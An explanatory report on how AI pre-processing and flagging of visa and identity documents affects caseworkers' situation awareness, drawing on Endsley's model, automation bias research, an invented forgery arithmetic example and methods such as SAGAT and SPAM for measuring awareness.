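# Keeping officers aware of the case when AI pre-processes and flags their documents

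## What an officer does when an AI has read the file first

Document verification means deciding whether the papers a person gives a public authority are genuine, complete and consistent with one another. Visa and asylum caseworkers, passport and border staff, benefits reviewers and court reviewers all do it. In this report, "officer" refers to all of them, as the people who must make that decision and answer for it afterwards.

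Increasingly, an AI system reads the file first instead of a person. Before any officer opens the file, the system may sort it, copy data out of it, summarise it, highlight passages or add a flag, which marks a file, document or passage as needing attention. These steps are called pre-processing. They save reading time, which is a large part of their appeal to agencies with long queues. The worry is that someone who has read forty pages of a file knows things about the case that a flag does not include. Researchers who study people working with machines call such knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley's model divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will follow.

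### From arrival to decision

Visa work is a convenient example because its rules are public and detailed. The 2024 edition of the European Commission's *Visa Code Handbook* sets out what consulates do for the Schengen states, the European countries that share a short-stay visa.

Consulate staff first check that the application includes a signed form, a valid travel document, a photograph, the fee and, where the rules require them, fingerprints. Without these the application is inadmissible and goes no further. Even this check takes some care, because the passport must normally stay valid for three months after the planned departure, have two blank pages and be no more than ten years old, and there are exceptions for urgent and humanitarian cases.

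The officer then checks whether the document is authentic. For passports, the Commission recommends comparing the document with a genuine specimen, checking the numbering, printing and stitching of the pages, and using ultraviolet lamps and magnifiers. The British government's *Guidance on examining identity documents* explains that a magnifier shows poor print quality or damage around a photograph, and that a lamp behind the paper shows the watermark.

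A bank statement or a degree certificate has fewer such features, so somebody often has to check with the issuer. The Home Office's *Document verification checks* (2016), guidance for British caseworkers, requires the verifying officer to record whom they contacted, what they asked and the full reply, and to leave out speculation. The result can be genuine, false, or unable to verify. If the document is false, the caseworker must disregard the information in it and then consider separately whether the applicant knew it was false. The consequences of an inconclusive check depend on the immigration route. In an asylum case, for instance, the caseworker must explain how much weight they gave the unverified document.

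Checking consistency is harder to describe as a procedure. The officer compares the documents with each other and with the applicant's story. The Commission's examples of inconsistencies include a jewellery trader with an invitation to a medical conference and a tourist whose cheap hotel is in an industrial area. UK Visas and Immigration's *Visit guidance* (2015), which the agency still updates, requires supporting documents to agree with the application form on finance and income. To make these comparisons, the officer must have read both documents and still remember the first when looking at the second.

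One of the Commission's cases shows how much judgement a small discrepancy can require. An English teacher from Algiers receives a visa for a refresher course in Malta after presenting a flight reservation through Rome, but the stamps in his passport are from Barcelona. When he next applies, the consulate concludes that he had always meant to go to Spain and refuses him. The Commission calls this refusal premature because there were no direct flights, Barcelona was another possible stopover, and that route took no longer than the one through Rome. If the consulate had doubts, it should have interviewed him.

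The officer makes the final decision to grant or refuse the application. How closely the officer examines it first depends on the risk the applicant presents, and the Commission lists nationality, local circumstances, profile and personal history as grounds for closer examination. So some sorting of files into easy and difficult existed long before automation.

### Where the AI comes in

Automated sorting assigns a file to a queue or to a particular officer. Canada's immigration department (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, or IRCC) does this for several kinds of application, according to its *Uses of technology across the department*. With automated sorting, officers no longer see the mix of files as it arrives, and an officer who receives only routine files may slowly lose a feel for what an odd one looks like. A file's place in the routine queue is also a hint to the officer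 that the file is fine.

When an AI extracts a document's contents into fields, the officer can read "balance: 4,200" on a screen without looking at the bank statement. The digits on the statement may sit slightly out of line with the rest of the row, but the extracted field doesn't show this or other visual signs that the content is false. Manual data entry is tedious, but it forces someone to look at each page.

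With a summary, the officer no longer decides what in the file matters. Suppose a system summarised the Maltese case as "one previous visa, stamps from Spain, declared destination Malta". The summary would be accurate but would omit the flight reservation through Rome, which showed that the man had to change planes somewhere. The reservation would be a missing fact, a detail that is in the source documents but not in the summary, and the officer could not detect it by reading the summary more carefully. Highlighting has a similar but milder effect. All the text is still on the screen, but the highlighting determines where the officer looks first, and the officer may only skim the paragraphs that are not highlighted.

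Flagging replaces the officer's first search for problems. The officer starts from the system's suspicion or, if there is no flag, from no particular suspicion. The stamps from Barcelona would make a good flag, since they did not match the declared destination, but the refusal would still have been premature. Even when a flag is correct, the officer still has to do all the interpretation, and the flag may make that work look finished. Agencies can also keep flags from the officers who decide cases. The outputs of one Canadian fraud-pattern tool do not go directly to the officers who decide individual applications, according to IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS*.

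When the system recommends an outcome, the officer sees the recommendation before forming a view of the case. Some agencies go further and let the system make part of the decision. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that approves eligibility for the most routine applications from visitors who want to extend their stay, while an officer does the security and criminal checks. No officer assesses eligibility for those applications. Because the tool cannot refuse anyone, its mistakes at this stage are approvals that an officer might have questioned.

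Not everything on this list is strictly AI. IRCC's *Processing aids* describes Chinook, a tool that shows officers application data in simplified form. The department says Chinook doesn't use AI or make recommendations. This distinction matters less for the officer's grasp of the case, because an officer can read a row of data in place of the documents whether or not AI produced the row. Officers can usually still open the originals, but only observation can show whether they do so when busy.

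### Names for the errors

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-reliance that in severe cases persists even when the user has contradictory evidence. The bias leads to two kinds of error.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Say an AI checks passports well but was never trained to check payslips. A file with a genuine passport and a forged payslip arrives without a flag. The officer approves it, but would have phoned the employer if no AI had screened the file.

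A commission error means following a system's output when it is wrong. For example, a registry changes the layout of its birth certificates, the AI flags a genuine new certificate as altered, and the officer refuses the application without contacting the registry. Kahn and colleagues recount a well-known real case that involved accounting software rather than AI. A faulty system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people trusted the system's figures over substantial evidence that the figures were wrong.

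Both errors occur under controlled conditions. In *Automation*, an old report for NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates do a simulated flight task on a 486 personal computer. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events they needed to respond to. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and its users followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid was not.

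The aided students in that experiment did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for the unaided students, so the total alone would have made the aid look like a success. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so a belief that it never failed does not explain why they missed the unannounced events. Skitka measured responses and did not test how well the students understood what was on their screens. Students using a joystick are also doing very different work from caseworkers, although expertise may protect people less than one would hope. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, reports that both novices and experts become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not cure it.

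Prevalence is the share of items that really have the problem being looked for. If 2 bank statements in every 100 are forgeries, the prevalence of forgery among bank statements is 2%. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of problem items when they are rare. An officer who sees a forged statement every hour will catch most of them, but would miss a larger share if equally well-made forgeries came only once a month. The usual explanations are that people stop searching sooner, or that after a long run of items with nothing wrong, they need stronger evidence to call something a problem. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport baggage screening, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

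Automation bias and the low-prevalence effect are easy to confuse because both can lead an officer to approve a forged document in an unflagged file. But even an officer who completely distrusts the AI could miss a forgery because of the low-prevalence effect. Forgeries are rare in unflagged files, and a better AI makes them rarer there.

### Ten thousand files

An example with numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. All the numbers in it are invented.

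An office receives 10,000 files, of which 200 contain a forgery, a prevalence of 2%. IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), a set of notes on immigration fraud, gives a real figure of similar size. In 2024 the department checked more than 650,000 letters of acceptance with schools, and about 14,000 (2.2%) did not match the schools' records. Not all of these mismatches were forgeries. About a quarter were resolved when the applicant produced a letter that the school could verify, and many came from mistakes by the applicant or the school.

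Suppose that in unaided review, where an officer checks every file without seeing any AI output, the officer finds 70% of the forgeries, or 140 of 200.

Suppose an AI reads the files first. It flags 90% of the forged files, which is 180, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 sound ones, which is 490. The officer receives 670 flagged files, of which roughly one in four contains a forgery. Of the 9,330 unflagged files, 20 are forged, or about one in 467.

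The officer should do well on flagged files, where forgeries are common and the flag hints at where to look. Suppose the officer confirms 90% of the correct flags, or 162 forgeries. If the officer still searches unflagged files as carefully as before and finds 70% of the forgeries in them, that adds 14, for a total of 176. If the officer has come to assume that unflagged files are fine and finds only 10%, that adds 2, for a total of 164.

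Both totals are above 140, so the office has gained from the AI either way. Because officers are less attentive, the office misses 12 more of the 200 forgeries, a difference small enough to be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation.

Then the AI gets worse, perhaps because forgers have switched to a template that wasn't in its training data. It now flags only 50% of forged files, so the officer confirms 90 forgeries among the flagged files and another 100 go unflagged. The attentive officer finds 70 of those, for a total of 160, while the inattentive officer finds 10, for a total of 100. That is 40 fewer than an officer with no AI would find.

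| Forgeries found, out of 200 | AI flags 90% of forged files | AI flags 50% of forged files |
|---|---|---|
| Officer still searches unflagged files (finds 70%) | 176 | 160 |
| Officer hardly searches them (finds 10%) | 164 | 100 |
| Unaided review | 140 | 140 |

To generalize the table, let *d* be the share of forged files that the AI flags, and *s* the share of forgeries that the officer finds among unflagged files. The officer then finds 200 × (0.9*d* + *s*(1 − *d*)) forgeries. With *s* at 0.7, this number never drops below 140, however few forgeries the AI flags. With *s* at 0.1, it drops below 140 when *d* is under 0.75. The less attentive officer misses 120 × (1 − *d*) more forgeries than the other, which is 12 when the AI flags 90% of forgeries and 60 when it flags half.

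The slip would be hard to notice from the number of flags, which falls only from 670 to 590 because most flags were false and the number of false ones barely changes. Confirmed forgeries fall much further, from 162 to 90, but a manager could take that to mean that fewer applicants are submitting forgeries. The office has no list of the forgeries it missed, and they are discovered late, if at all. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *International Student Program reforms controlled growth, fell short on improving integrity* describes three investigations in which the immigration department identified 800 study permits, issued between 2018 and 2023, whose holders had used fraudulent documents or misrepresented information. Most of these people had gone on to apply for other permits.

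For an officer with a quota, the drop from 70% to 10% is a sensible response to how few forgeries the unflagged files contain, and it would be unfair to call it laziness. Before the AI came, an officer reading with full attention found one forgery in every 71 files. Among the unflagged files, the same effort finds one in every 666. A manager who insists on a full reading of all 9,330 unflagged files gives up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. The case for continuing to search rests almost entirely on the days when the AI is failing, and on those days the officer has no sign that anything is different.

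The attentive officer's 14 extra finds in the example rest on the assumption that the forgeries the AI misses are no harder for a person to spot than the rest. If the AI misses the best-made ones, the officer may well miss them too, and the gain would be smaller. The example also leaves out the 490 genuine files that the AI flagged. If the officer wrongly upheld even one in ten of those flags, 49 people with genuine papers would face a finding of forgery. These commission errors would not show up in a count of forgeries found.

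The totals also don't measure what the officer understood. An officer can confirm that a bank statement is forged because a red box surrounds the altered figure, without knowing why the applicant needed to show that money or what else in the file depends on it.

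## Endsley's model of situation awareness, applied to a file

Mica Endsley, an industrial engineer who later served as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, published her definition of situation awareness in 1988 and the full theory in 1995. Much of the early work concerned pilots. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reproduces her formal wording of the three levels, which limits perception and understanding to elements "within a volume of time and space" and projection to "the near future".

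A pilot who reads on a gauge that 900 kilos of fuel remain has reached Level 1, perception. Level 2, comprehension, is working out that this is too little for the planned route against today's headwind. Level 3, projection, is foreseeing that the aircraft will have to divert within twenty minutes. A pilot who misreads the gauge will probably get the other two levels wrong as well, but one who reads it correctly can still fail to understand what the number means.

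*A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) explains that Endsley uses "situation awareness" for a state of knowledge and "situation assessment" for the process of reaching it. An officer assesses a case by opening the documents, comparing them and perhaps phoning an issuer. The officer's awareness is what they then know about the case. Pre-processing takes over part of the assessment, and even when it does that part very well, the officer may end up knowing less.

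A person's goals and attention both affect their situation awareness. Goals determine which elements matter. A visa officer reads a bank statement to learn whether the applicant can pay for the trip, while a money-laundering investigator reads the same page to learn who sent the payments. Attention limits how many of these elements a person takes in. Goals direct attention, but a striking item, such as a cockpit alarm or a flag on a file, can also capture it.

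Working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once, limits how many elements someone can combine. An officer who compares a salary in one document with payments in another has to remember the first number while looking for the second, and a phone call in between may make them forget it. Mental models reduce how much an officer has to work out. For example, an officer who knows how employers in a country usually pay their staff doesn't have to puzzle over every line of a statement. The mental model also provides default values for whatever the officer hasn't checked, such as that a monthly credit from a company is a salary. These defaults save a lot of time but are sometimes wrong.

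The model separates awareness from decisions and performance. As *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* notes, even a good decision-maker can decide badly if their picture of the situation is wrong, and poor training can lead to a bad decision even when the picture is perfect. An officer who approves a file that merits approval without reading it has made the right decision with almost no awareness of the case. Another officer may understand a file completely and still misapply the rule on funds.

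Awareness and performance often go together. The National Academies cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, from military operations, aviation and other fields, where awareness predicted performance. That count does not show how strong the link was or how often researchers found no link, and the work of pilots and soldiers is very different from that of visa officers.

### One visa file

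Suppose an accounts clerk applies on 10 June for a visa to spend three weeks in August with her sister in Lisbon. Everything in this example is invented, and the amounts are in euros. Besides the form, her file contains:

- A bank statement for March to May, with a credit of 550 from her employer at the end of each month, a cash deposit of 3,000 on 27 May and a closing balance of 4,200.
- A letter dated 5 June, in which her employer states that she has worked full-time since 2021, earns 1,100 a month and has leave for the first three weeks of August.
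- A scan of her passport, with the stamps from her earlier travel. She has been to Spain twice on short-stay visas and left on time both times. This year she entered Jordan on 4 March and left on 22 May.

At Level 1 the officer notices these figures and dates, along with physical features such as a blurred letterhead or a misaligned digit. Much of this detail will turn out not to matter. The officer can fail at this level just by never turning to the page with the Jordanian stamps.

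At Level 2 the officer sees that 550 is half of 1,100 and works out what that means for the application. The letter supports the claims that the clerk can afford the trip and has a job to come back to, and an inflated salary would weaken both. But an officer who has also noticed the Jordanian stamps may realise that she was abroad for most of the period the statement covers. Half pay during a long absence would produce exactly these credits. The stamps also affect how the officer interprets the cash deposit, which came five days after her return. It could be a gift from relatives in Jordan, wages she earned there, or a loan to improve the balance, which would otherwise be 1,200.

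An officer who has put this picture together will more easily notice details that don't fit it. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* describes how such deviations "stick out". If the bank statement showed that the clerk's card was used in person at a grocery shop in her home town in April, this officer would wonder who had the card, while an officer who had read only the statement would just see a purchase of groceries.

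Level 3 has two parts in a visa case. The officer has to foresee what a further check would show, and what is likely to follow if the visa goes through. The checks come first, because the possible explanations of the missing 550 predict different results:

| Check | The clerk was on half pay while abroad | The letter doubles her real salary | The job does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the number on the letter | The employer confirms 1,100 | The writer of the letter confirms 1,100 | A friend confirms 1,100 |
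| Ask for the January and February statements | Credits of 1,100 | Credits of 550 | Possibly no credits at all |
| Find the company's number independently and phone it | The company confirms the salary and the leave | The company may give the lower figure | The company has never heard of her |

Calling the number on the letter is the quickest check, but the officer would learn almost nothing from it because the answer is likely to be the same under all three explanations. The older bank statements would distinguish them fairly well, and the clerk could send those in a day. An officer who cannot make this projection may choose the phone call, hear the letter confirmed and record that the employer verified it.

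If the officer approves the visa and the half-pay explanation is right, the clerk will probably visit her sister and go home, as she did after both trips to Spain. If there is no job, she has one less reason to return, although her record still counts in her favour. The approval also becomes evidence in her next application. If a false letter helped her get this visa, the next officer starts from a travel history that looks better than it should. Something similar happened in the Canadian study-permit investigations, where most of the permit holders went on to apply for other permits.

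In *Situation Awareness*, a commentary that supports the concept, Wickens (2015) singles out Level 3 as important and difficult. Level 3 may be harder in one respect for a visa officer than for a pilot, because the officer gets less feedback. A pilot who misjudges the fuel finds out the same day, but a visa officer may never learn whether the traveller went home.

### What a flag supplies

Suppose an AI pre-processes the clerk's file and draws a red box around the cash deposit. This gives the officer a Level 1 item more reliably than reading ninety lines of transactions late in the afternoon. The red box doesn't show where the money may have come from, or whether 1,200 would be enough for someone staying with her sister. If the officer refuses the visa and writes "large unexplained deposit", the officer has copied the flag into the decision without anyone working out what the deposit meant.

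A more capable system could compare the documents and flag that the salary is 1,100 in the letter but 550 in the statement. Knowing that the documents disagree is perhaps half of Level 2. To understand what the disagreement means for the claim, the officer still needs the Jordanian stamps, which the system would not flag because nothing is wrong with them. Systems that flag problems generally don't mark the pages that explain them, so an officer who reads only the flagged passages sees a selection biased towards suspicion.

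A language model could go further and write a note suggesting that the clerk was on reduced pay while abroad and that the January and February statements would settle the question. The note has content at all three levels, but it is less clear whether the officer who reads it has awareness at all three. People do come to understand a case from a colleague's note, so requiring the officer to build that awareness alone would be too strict.

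One way to test whether an officer understood the AI's note is to change a fact. Suppose the clerk mentions in an interview that her employer had sent her to Jordan on full pay. An officer who understood the note sees at once that the half-pay explanation fails and the salary gap is unexplained again, while one who remembers only that the AI had an explanation for the gap will carry on as before.

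Flags can also change the officer's goal. The office wants to know whether the clerk's claims hold up, but an officer who sees two flags on the screen may turn to the easier question of whether both have been dealt with. Since goals determine which elements matter, an officer working on the easier question needs to know much less. That officer might be aware of everything the smaller task requires and feel well informed about the case.

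Endsley also sorted failures of awareness by level. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, a study of incident reports from hospitals, reproduces her list, and each entry has a counterpart in the clerk's file:

| Level | Error in Endsley's list | Example in the visa file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data not available | The scan lacks the page with the Jordanian stamps |
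| 1 | Data hard to detect | The stamps are faint and overlap |
| 1 | Failure to observe data | The officer reads the extracted fields and never opens the passport scan |
| 1 | Misperception | The officer reads 4 March as 3 April |
| 1 | Memory loss | After a phone call the officer no longer remembers the salary in the letter |
| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | The officer doesn't know that local employers offer half pay during long absences |
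| 2 | Wrong mental model | The officer assumes the pay customs of another country |
| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | The officer assumes that an unflagged passport contains nothing of interest |
| 3 | Missing or incomplete mental model | The officer doesn't realise how easily a friend could answer the number on the letter |
| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | The officer treats two punctual returns from Spain as proof of a third |

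Pre-processing should help with some of these. Software can put both salaries side by side, so that nobody has to remember one of them, and it may read a faint stamp better than a tired person. But it probably makes failure to observe data and over-reliance on defaults worse, because it gives the officer a reason not to look.

Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, argued in Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994) that faulty awareness causes far more trouble than no awareness. He offered this as a practitioner's opinion and gave no figures, but his point applies to a pre-processed file, where the officer always has some picture of the case and may not know how little information it is based on.

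### Awareness of the AI and of colleagues

Endsley has since extended the model to people who work with AI, and in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* divides the awareness they need into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. For an officer, taskwork awareness is knowing the case. Agent awareness is knowing what the AI has done, what it is doing and how well it is doing it. Teamwork awareness is knowing who is responsible for what, among both people and machines. The National Academies committee adds awareness of oneself, such as knowing when one is too tired, or too new to a kind of case, to handle it well.

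The AI belongs on this list because officers need to know what it read and checked to interpret a missing flag. Suppose the clerk photographed her passport with her phone and the flash bleached out the page with the Jordanian stamps. The AI extracts the two trips to Spain and raises no flag on her travel history. This could mean that the AI read every stamp and found nothing odd, that it couldn't read one of the pages, or that nobody set it up to compare travel dates with bank credits. All three look the same on the screen unless the designers make the difference visible. An officer who knows that the AI couldn't read one page will open it, and will probably find the explanation for the salary gap.

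The committee's list of what people may need to know about an AI includes its status, its assignments, the validity of the data beneath its output, its confidence, its ability to do the task and its next actions. For the clerk's file, that comes to a handful of questions:

- Which documents did the AI receive, and which pages could it not read?
- Which checks did it finish, and which did it not run?
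- How certain was it of the figures it extracted?
- Can it handle statements from this bank, in this language and layout?
- What will the system do next if the officer does nothing?

Some of the answers belong to the officer's mental model and others to situation awareness. Officers can learn in training that the AI handles glare badly, and this lasting knowledge becomes part of their mental model. Knowing that it failed on one page of this passport is situation awareness, which only the screen can provide. The committee points out that knowledge of who does which task used to be stable enough to belong to the mental model, but has to become part of situation awareness when people and AI swap tasks during the work. Software updates could have a similar effect in a visa office. If the AI couldn't read handwritten letters last month and now can, an officer's knowledge of its limits is out of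 date.

Endsley also says that displays of what a system is doing or about to do support situation awareness, while explanations of what it has done mainly build mental models.

An office is a team even without an AI. The counter clerk may have handled the original passport, and a colleague may have phoned the bank and left a note in another database. Under Endsley's definition of team awareness, each member must have the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. The deciding officer must therefore have the information the decision requires, even if a colleague already has it. Team members need the same information only where their tasks overlap. Canada keeps one fraud-pattern tool's output away from deciding officers, which is compatible with good team awareness if those officers can decide properly without it.

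The committee wrote this for military operations that combine several services and domains, and it lists ways of improving people's awareness of AI systems as a research gap. The questions above therefore apply a reasoned proposal to office work, and are not based on observations of officers doing better with the answers.

### Whether the concept explains anything

Researchers have argued about situation awareness for as long as they have used it, and one complaint is that the concept is circular. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, accepts the term as a description of something people experience but warns against using it as a cause. He argues that researchers who treat awareness as an object inside the head risk presenting it as the cause of itself. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness: Valid or fallacious?*, describe the circular argument that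 someone made an error because they lost awareness, and that the error proves they lost it.

An agency could easily make this mistake. If an officer approves a forged bank statement and the internal review concludes that the officer "lost situation awareness", the conclusion adds nothing to the fact that the officer missed the forgery. A finding that the officer never opened the statement, because the balance was already on the screen as an extracted field, would help explain the error and give the agency something to change. Flach's position allows for such a finding, since he wants the description to lead to research on how design affects performance. But to avoid circular reasoning, the reviewer needs evidence, independent of the outcome, of what the officer knew, and getting it is a problem of measurement.

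Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue more broadly that some popular concepts in the field are folk models, which replace one label with another, resist any attempt to falsify them and spread to situations they were never meant for. Their worked example is complacency about automation, but Carsten and Vanderhaegen recount that the criticism also covers loss of situation awareness.

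Endsley's model seems to withstand the first part of the charge better than complacency does, because it separates problems that a review would lump together by calling the officer complacent. "The officer had not seen the Jordanian stamps" and "the officer had seen them but had not connected them with the salary" describe different problems with different remedies, and asking the officer at the right moment can show either statement to be false.

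The complaint about overuse is harder to answer. Hitchcock, who was friendly to the idea, thought awareness was a significant part of practically everything sentient creatures do, including babysitting, and the definitions he collected included "skill" and "sixth sense". A concept that broad needs narrowing before anyone can use it to design a screen.

Dekker and Hollnagel propose putting less emphasis on uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. For an agency, that could mean logging which documents officers open and for how long. Such logs would be useful, and harder to dispute than a judgement about what somebody understood. But they wouldn't show whether an officer understood a document, which is the concern with pre-processing. An officer who opened the passport and understood the stamps would leave the same log as one who looked only at the photograph.

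Another question is what the officer should be aware of. Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote Sarter and Woods, two researchers on cockpit automation, who thought it futile to try to identify the most important contents of awareness because the meaning of any data depends on context. Hitchcock's example is altitude, which can mean height above the ground or above sea level. Similarly, a balance of 4,200 in a bank statement means one thing as a closing figure after a large deposit and another as a three-month average.

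Visa rules help here by fixing some questions in advance, such as whether the applicant has enough money, but they can't fix all of them. No checklist would include Jordanian stamps as evidence about a salary, and the stamps matter in this file only because of the dates on the bank statement. *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015) goes further and objects to treating mind and situation as two separate systems.

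Dekker returned to the subject in 2015, objecting that the concept belongs to a culture that blames individuals and overlooks the system around them. Endsley answered her critics several times that year. SA Technologies, the company she runs, lists three such pieces, including "Situation awareness: Operationally necessary and scientifically grounded". In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) reviews the criticisms of her model and concludes that they rest on misreadings of it, and Wickens agrees. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen's summary of the exchange with Dekker, she defended awareness as a distinct construct that helps diagnose poor system design, and denied that using it means blaming the operator.

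Both of them have a point about officers. If forty officers use the same screen and thirty of them can't say where an applicant has travelled, the screen is the most likely cause, and the concept has been used as Endsley intends. But officers answer personally for their decisions, and an agency that tested one officer after one bad approval could easily put the result in a personnel file and leave the screen unchanged, which the theory does not prevent.

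### Whether awareness belongs to the whole system

Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed an alternative, distributed situation awareness, in 2006. As *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* describes their theory, awareness belongs to a network of people and technical devices, each holding part of the relevant information from its own angle and according to its own goals. It doesn't matter which of them holds a given item, as long as the item reaches the right place at the right time. Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) used this theory to reply to Dekker in *Broken components versus broken systems*. They would share his objections if the concept of awareness meant looking for the faulty human component, but in their view systems, not people, lose situation awareness.

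The theory builds on Edwin Hutchins's studies of airline cockpits. No pilot remembers everything about the aircraft. The crew rely on instruments and procedures to store and calculate much of the information they act on. A visa office has always worked somewhat like this. The rules are in a handbook, the applicant's history is in a database, and a colleague knows which local banks issue statements without a stamp. From this point of view, a summary that saves the officer from reading forty pages is another shift of information within the network, and the fact that the officer now remembers less is not enough reason to object to it.

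The bleached-out passport page is a problem for the distributed theory. The office as a whole has the Jordanian stamps, since the clerk can bring the passport to the counter at any time. But the AI has no record of them and the officer doesn't know they exist, so the information is never passed on. The theory holds that one part of a system can compensate when another part's awareness degrades. In a visa office, the officer usually has to compensate for the AI, which takes enough understanding of the case to notice that something is missing. So even on the distributed view, the officer needs some awareness of the case, at least if the office has no other backup.

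The individual view also matters legally, because the officer decides and may have to defend the refusal in front of a judge, and "the system had the information" is a poor defence. The distributed view may well be better for designing a whole consulate's workflow, because it focuses on the handovers. Endsley's individual model fits the narrower question of what the person who signs has to understand.

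### Documents that stay still

Endsley developed her theory for dynamic systems, where the elements change while people watch them, and her definition refers to time, space and the near future. A pilot who misses a reading may never get it back, but the clerk's bank statement will show the same figures tomorrow. The officer can reread it, compare it with the letter or ask a colleague to look at it. Because the statement doesn't change, projection also loses some of its ordinary meaning.

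According to Wickens, how much people rely on working memory rather than long-term memory depends on how quickly the situation changes. If the file hardly changes, an officer has time to commit it to long-term memory or write notes, and the strain on working memory that makes flying hard mostly disappears. One could then argue that "situation awareness" just means having read and understood the file, and that research on reading comprehension would be a better guide than research on cockpits.

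The opposing argument is that much around the documents does change. The clerk may lose her job in July or send another statement. A colleague's enquiry to the bank may come back after the officer has formed a view. The officer also goes through dozens of files a day, with interruptions, and by three o'clock has forgotten some of what they knew about the clerk at ten. The AI's state differs from file to file too, since it reads all of one passport and half of the next. Endsley wrote in 2000 that people had plenty of data but too little usable information, both in the cockpit and "behind a desk", and that "intelligent systems" had often made the problem worse.

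Another difference is that some applicants forge bank statements, while nobody falsifies altimeter readings to deceive a pilot. In this respect the officer's work is harder. The officer may perceive every figure correctly, understand how the figures fit together, and still have a false picture because someone designed them to fit. The National Academies discuss a military version of this problem, in which an adversary quietly corrupts the data that people and AI systems rely on. They call for research on how people can detect such corruption, with attention to the biases of both people and AI systems.

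On balance, the model seems to fit a file well enough as a way of sorting what the officer has to notice, understand and foresee. It fits best where things change, as with pending enquiries or what the AI managed to read. Measured results from aviation seem to apply less well, because the consequences of losing awareness are so different. A pilot taking over from an autopilot may have only seconds to rebuild a picture of the aircraft, while a visa officer can usually rebuild a picture of the case by reading the file for ten minutes, provided the officer realises this is necessary.

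## How an officer's awareness can be measured

The most direct way to find out what an officer knows about a case is to take the file away and ask. Endsley developed a technique for doing this in simulators, and other researchers have added other measures of awareness. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) found 38 measures in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews. Some use questions with right and wrong answers, others use ratings by the person or an observer, and a few record bodily signals such as eye movements.

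### Three ways of asking

Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers work out what someone doing the task needs to know and write questions about it at all three levels. Then they start a simulated task, stop it at a moment the participant cannot predict, and hide the displays. The participant answers from memory, and then the task resumes. The researchers score the answers by comparing them with those of experts who had full knowledge of the situation.

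Moens and colleagues recommend waiting at least three minutes before the first stop, leaving three to six minutes between stops, asking about 10 to 15 questions each time and keeping each stop to two minutes or less. They also advise against adding up the scores for different levels of awareness. Researchers don't always follow these rules. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight-simulator study, participants turned away from the displays to answer 38 questions on paper, spread over six stops of up to five minutes. The stops came at fixed points, and the researchers added all the correct answers into one score. A participant who misread the gauges could therefore get the same score as one who read them correctly but misunderstood what they meant.

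In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers question participants while the task continues and the displays stay visible. Participants can put off a question until a convenient moment. Researchers record whether each answer is correct and how long it took, because someone who knows the situation, or at least knows where to look, should answer faster. For example, an officer asked for the employer's name could look it up in the letter, and finding it in four seconds would suggest more awareness than finding it in forty.

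With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people judge their own awareness after the task. In the short form, they rate how much attention the task demanded, how much they could supply, and how well they understood the situation, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. The score is understanding − (demand − supply). An officer who gives a 6 for understanding and a 5 for each of the others scores 6. If an AI then starts pre-processing the files and the officer's demand rating falls to 2 while the other ratings stay the same, the score rises to 9, although the officer may know no more about the applicants than before.

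Most of this research took place in simulators. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise that may be the closest this research has come to desk work. Command staff answered SAGAT questions on their monitors at two set times each day, and the exercise resumed once they had answered. A visa office could do something similar with practice files.

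### How well the questions work

In her 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley compared SAGAT with SPAM by counting how often each detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected, such as between experts and novices. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. SPAM did so in 64%. These percentages are too high for both techniques if studies that found no difference were less likely to be published. Endsley also invented SAGAT herself, and all the evidence that Moens and colleagues found for its validity comes from her reviews, though these draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

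One objection is that the questions disturb the work. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or added to workload, while none of the 11 studies that looked for such an effect with SAGAT found one. This may be because SAGAT stops the task, while SPAM gives people a second task on top of the first. Even if performance doesn't suffer, the questions may change what people know. For example, a pilot who is asked how much fuel is left is reminded that fuel matters. Moens and colleagues think researchers still need to find out whether SAGAT alters awareness in this way.

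Another objection is that SAGAT tests memory, because participants answer with the displays hidden. Endsley found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. That seems to answer the objection better for pilots than for officers, who can always reread the letter. SPAM suits documents better because it leaves the displays visible, but if the AI's summary is still on the screen, a quick answer may show only that the officer can read it. A version for document work could hide the AI's output, leave the source documents open and time the answer. This version would need testing before anyone relied on it.

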